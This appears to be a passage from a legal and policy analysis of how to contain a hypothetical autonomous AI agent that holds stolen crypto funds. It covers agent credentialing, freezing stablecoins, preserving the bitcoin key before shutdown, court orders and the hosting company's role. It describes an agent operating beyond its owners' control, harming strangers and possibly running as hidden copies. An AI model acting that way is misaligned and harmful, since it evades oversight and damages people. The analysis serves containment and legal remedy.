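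That may be too optimistic, because Reid and colleagues find that although the technical standards exist, no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. They think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to set one up. The need is clear on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

AULA's benefits are also unproven. Its designers are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm that agents do with and without it, but have not yet published the results. They concede that someone with the means and the motive can still operate outside the scheme, and that nothing in it would stop a person from copying a freely available model onto a computer that ignores the rules.

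The scheme doesn't cover the bitcoin network either, since the network checks whether a signature is valid, not whether an agent has a credential. The test agent could keep spending its $0.9 million with anyone who would accept it. In version B, the scheme would help only if exchanges and hosting companies refused unregistered agents.

An expiring credential can also cause damage. If the hosting company checked credentials, it might close the test agent's server on the day the credential lapsed, destroying the only key to the bitcoin. The scheme's designers allow for notice periods and for narrowing an agent's powers before cancelling them. A good rule would stop the agent's trading at once but keep its server running until someone had dealt with the key.

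### Freezing the $2.1 million

The test agent's victims should first try to freeze the $1.8 million in stablecoins and the $0.3 million at the exchange, because the stablecoin issuer and the exchange can do this without touching the server. They should request both freezes at the same time and without warning the agent. If the exchange froze its balance on Monday and the issuer waited until Tuesday, the agent could swap its stablecoins for bitcoin overnight, leaving $2.7 million that no company could freeze.

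In version A, the company has been dissolved, so it cannot be a defendant. The victims would have to ask the court to restore it and freeze its assets at the same time, or seek an order against the founders if they had an arguable claim against them. The Crown could apply as the owner of the money. In version B, the victims would have to sue persons unknown in England or seek an attachment in an American state. American prosecutors could apply for a seizure warrant if they had evidence linking the money to a crime.

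### Securing the key before switching off

Switching the agent off straight away could make its bitcoin inaccessible. The key may exist only in the server's working memory, and cutting the power would then destroy it. Some sealed processors also save an encrypted copy of the key that the same program on the same chip can open after a restart. Engineers need to find out which design the agent uses before anyone touches the server.

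Someone must also keep the server running, because freezing the stablecoins could stop the agent from paying its hosting bill, and the hosting company might then close the account and accidentally destroy the key. Running the agent costs $100,000 a year, so a receiver could keep it going for about $1,900 a week, which is little compared with the $0.9 million that the receiver might recover.

In the meantime, the hosting company could block the agent's connections to trading sites while leaving the machine on, which would stop most new harm. The receiver or liquidator would then try to get the agent to send its bitcoin to a court-controlled wallet, starting with a small test payment. If the agent still obeyed the company's administrator account, a liquidator in version A might need only the founders' password, which a court could order them to hand over.

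Without a password, a receiver is less certain to succeed. Asking the agent might work, since Lobstar Wilde gave all its tokens to a stranger who asked for a few. Breaking into the software would need a court's permission and the hosting company's cooperation, because unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in England and the United States. The victims have no right to break in themselves.

If nobody can get the key, the court must decide how long to wait before shutting off the agent. Suppose engineers estimate a 50% chance of recovering the key within ten days, which makes waiting worth about $450,000 to the victims. If the agent is still costing strangers $20,000 a day, their losses over that period could reach $200,000, so waiting makes sense. At $50,000 a day, the losses could reach $500,000, and the court should shut the agent off immediately.

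Switching the agent off too early would probably make the $0.9 million permanently inaccessible and leave the victims with at most 42 cents in the dollar instead of 60.

### Who can ask for each step

| Step | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the $2.1 million | The victims, the Crown as owner, or a liquidator once the company is restored | The victims, or American prosecutors with evidence of a crime |
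| Secure the bitcoin key | A liquidator, using the company's accounts and passwords | A receiver appointed at the victims' request, or investigators with a warrant |
| Switch off the agent | A liquidator, by ending the hosting contract | The hosting company under its own terms, or the victims through an injunction |

The Crown could ask for the later steps in version A, but it would risk liability by taking control of the agent. A liquidator has a clearer role, because a restored company gets back its hosting contract along with its money.

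In version B, the hosting company may have done nothing wrong, but an English court might still order it to act. Judges already order internet providers to block websites that sell counterfeit goods. In *Cartier International v British Telecommunications* (2018), the UK Supreme Court decided that trademark owners who want a website blocked should normally pay the provider's cost of complying. Victims of an AI agent could ask for a similar order against its hosting company. They would need to show that somebody was committing a legal wrong through the company's server, which is difficult when nobody knows who set the agent running.

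People whom the agent has not yet harmed can report it to the hosting company or a regulator, but they would rarely have grounds to sue. Delaware's draft would let the Secretary of State suspend a registered AI company immediately. If an official had similar power over unregistered agents, they could act before anyone was harmed.

Whoever switches the agent off should first ask the hosting company to preserve the agent's files, which may identify its maker. They should also watch the agent's wallet afterwards. If money leaves it, another copy of the agent is running elsewhere with the same key.
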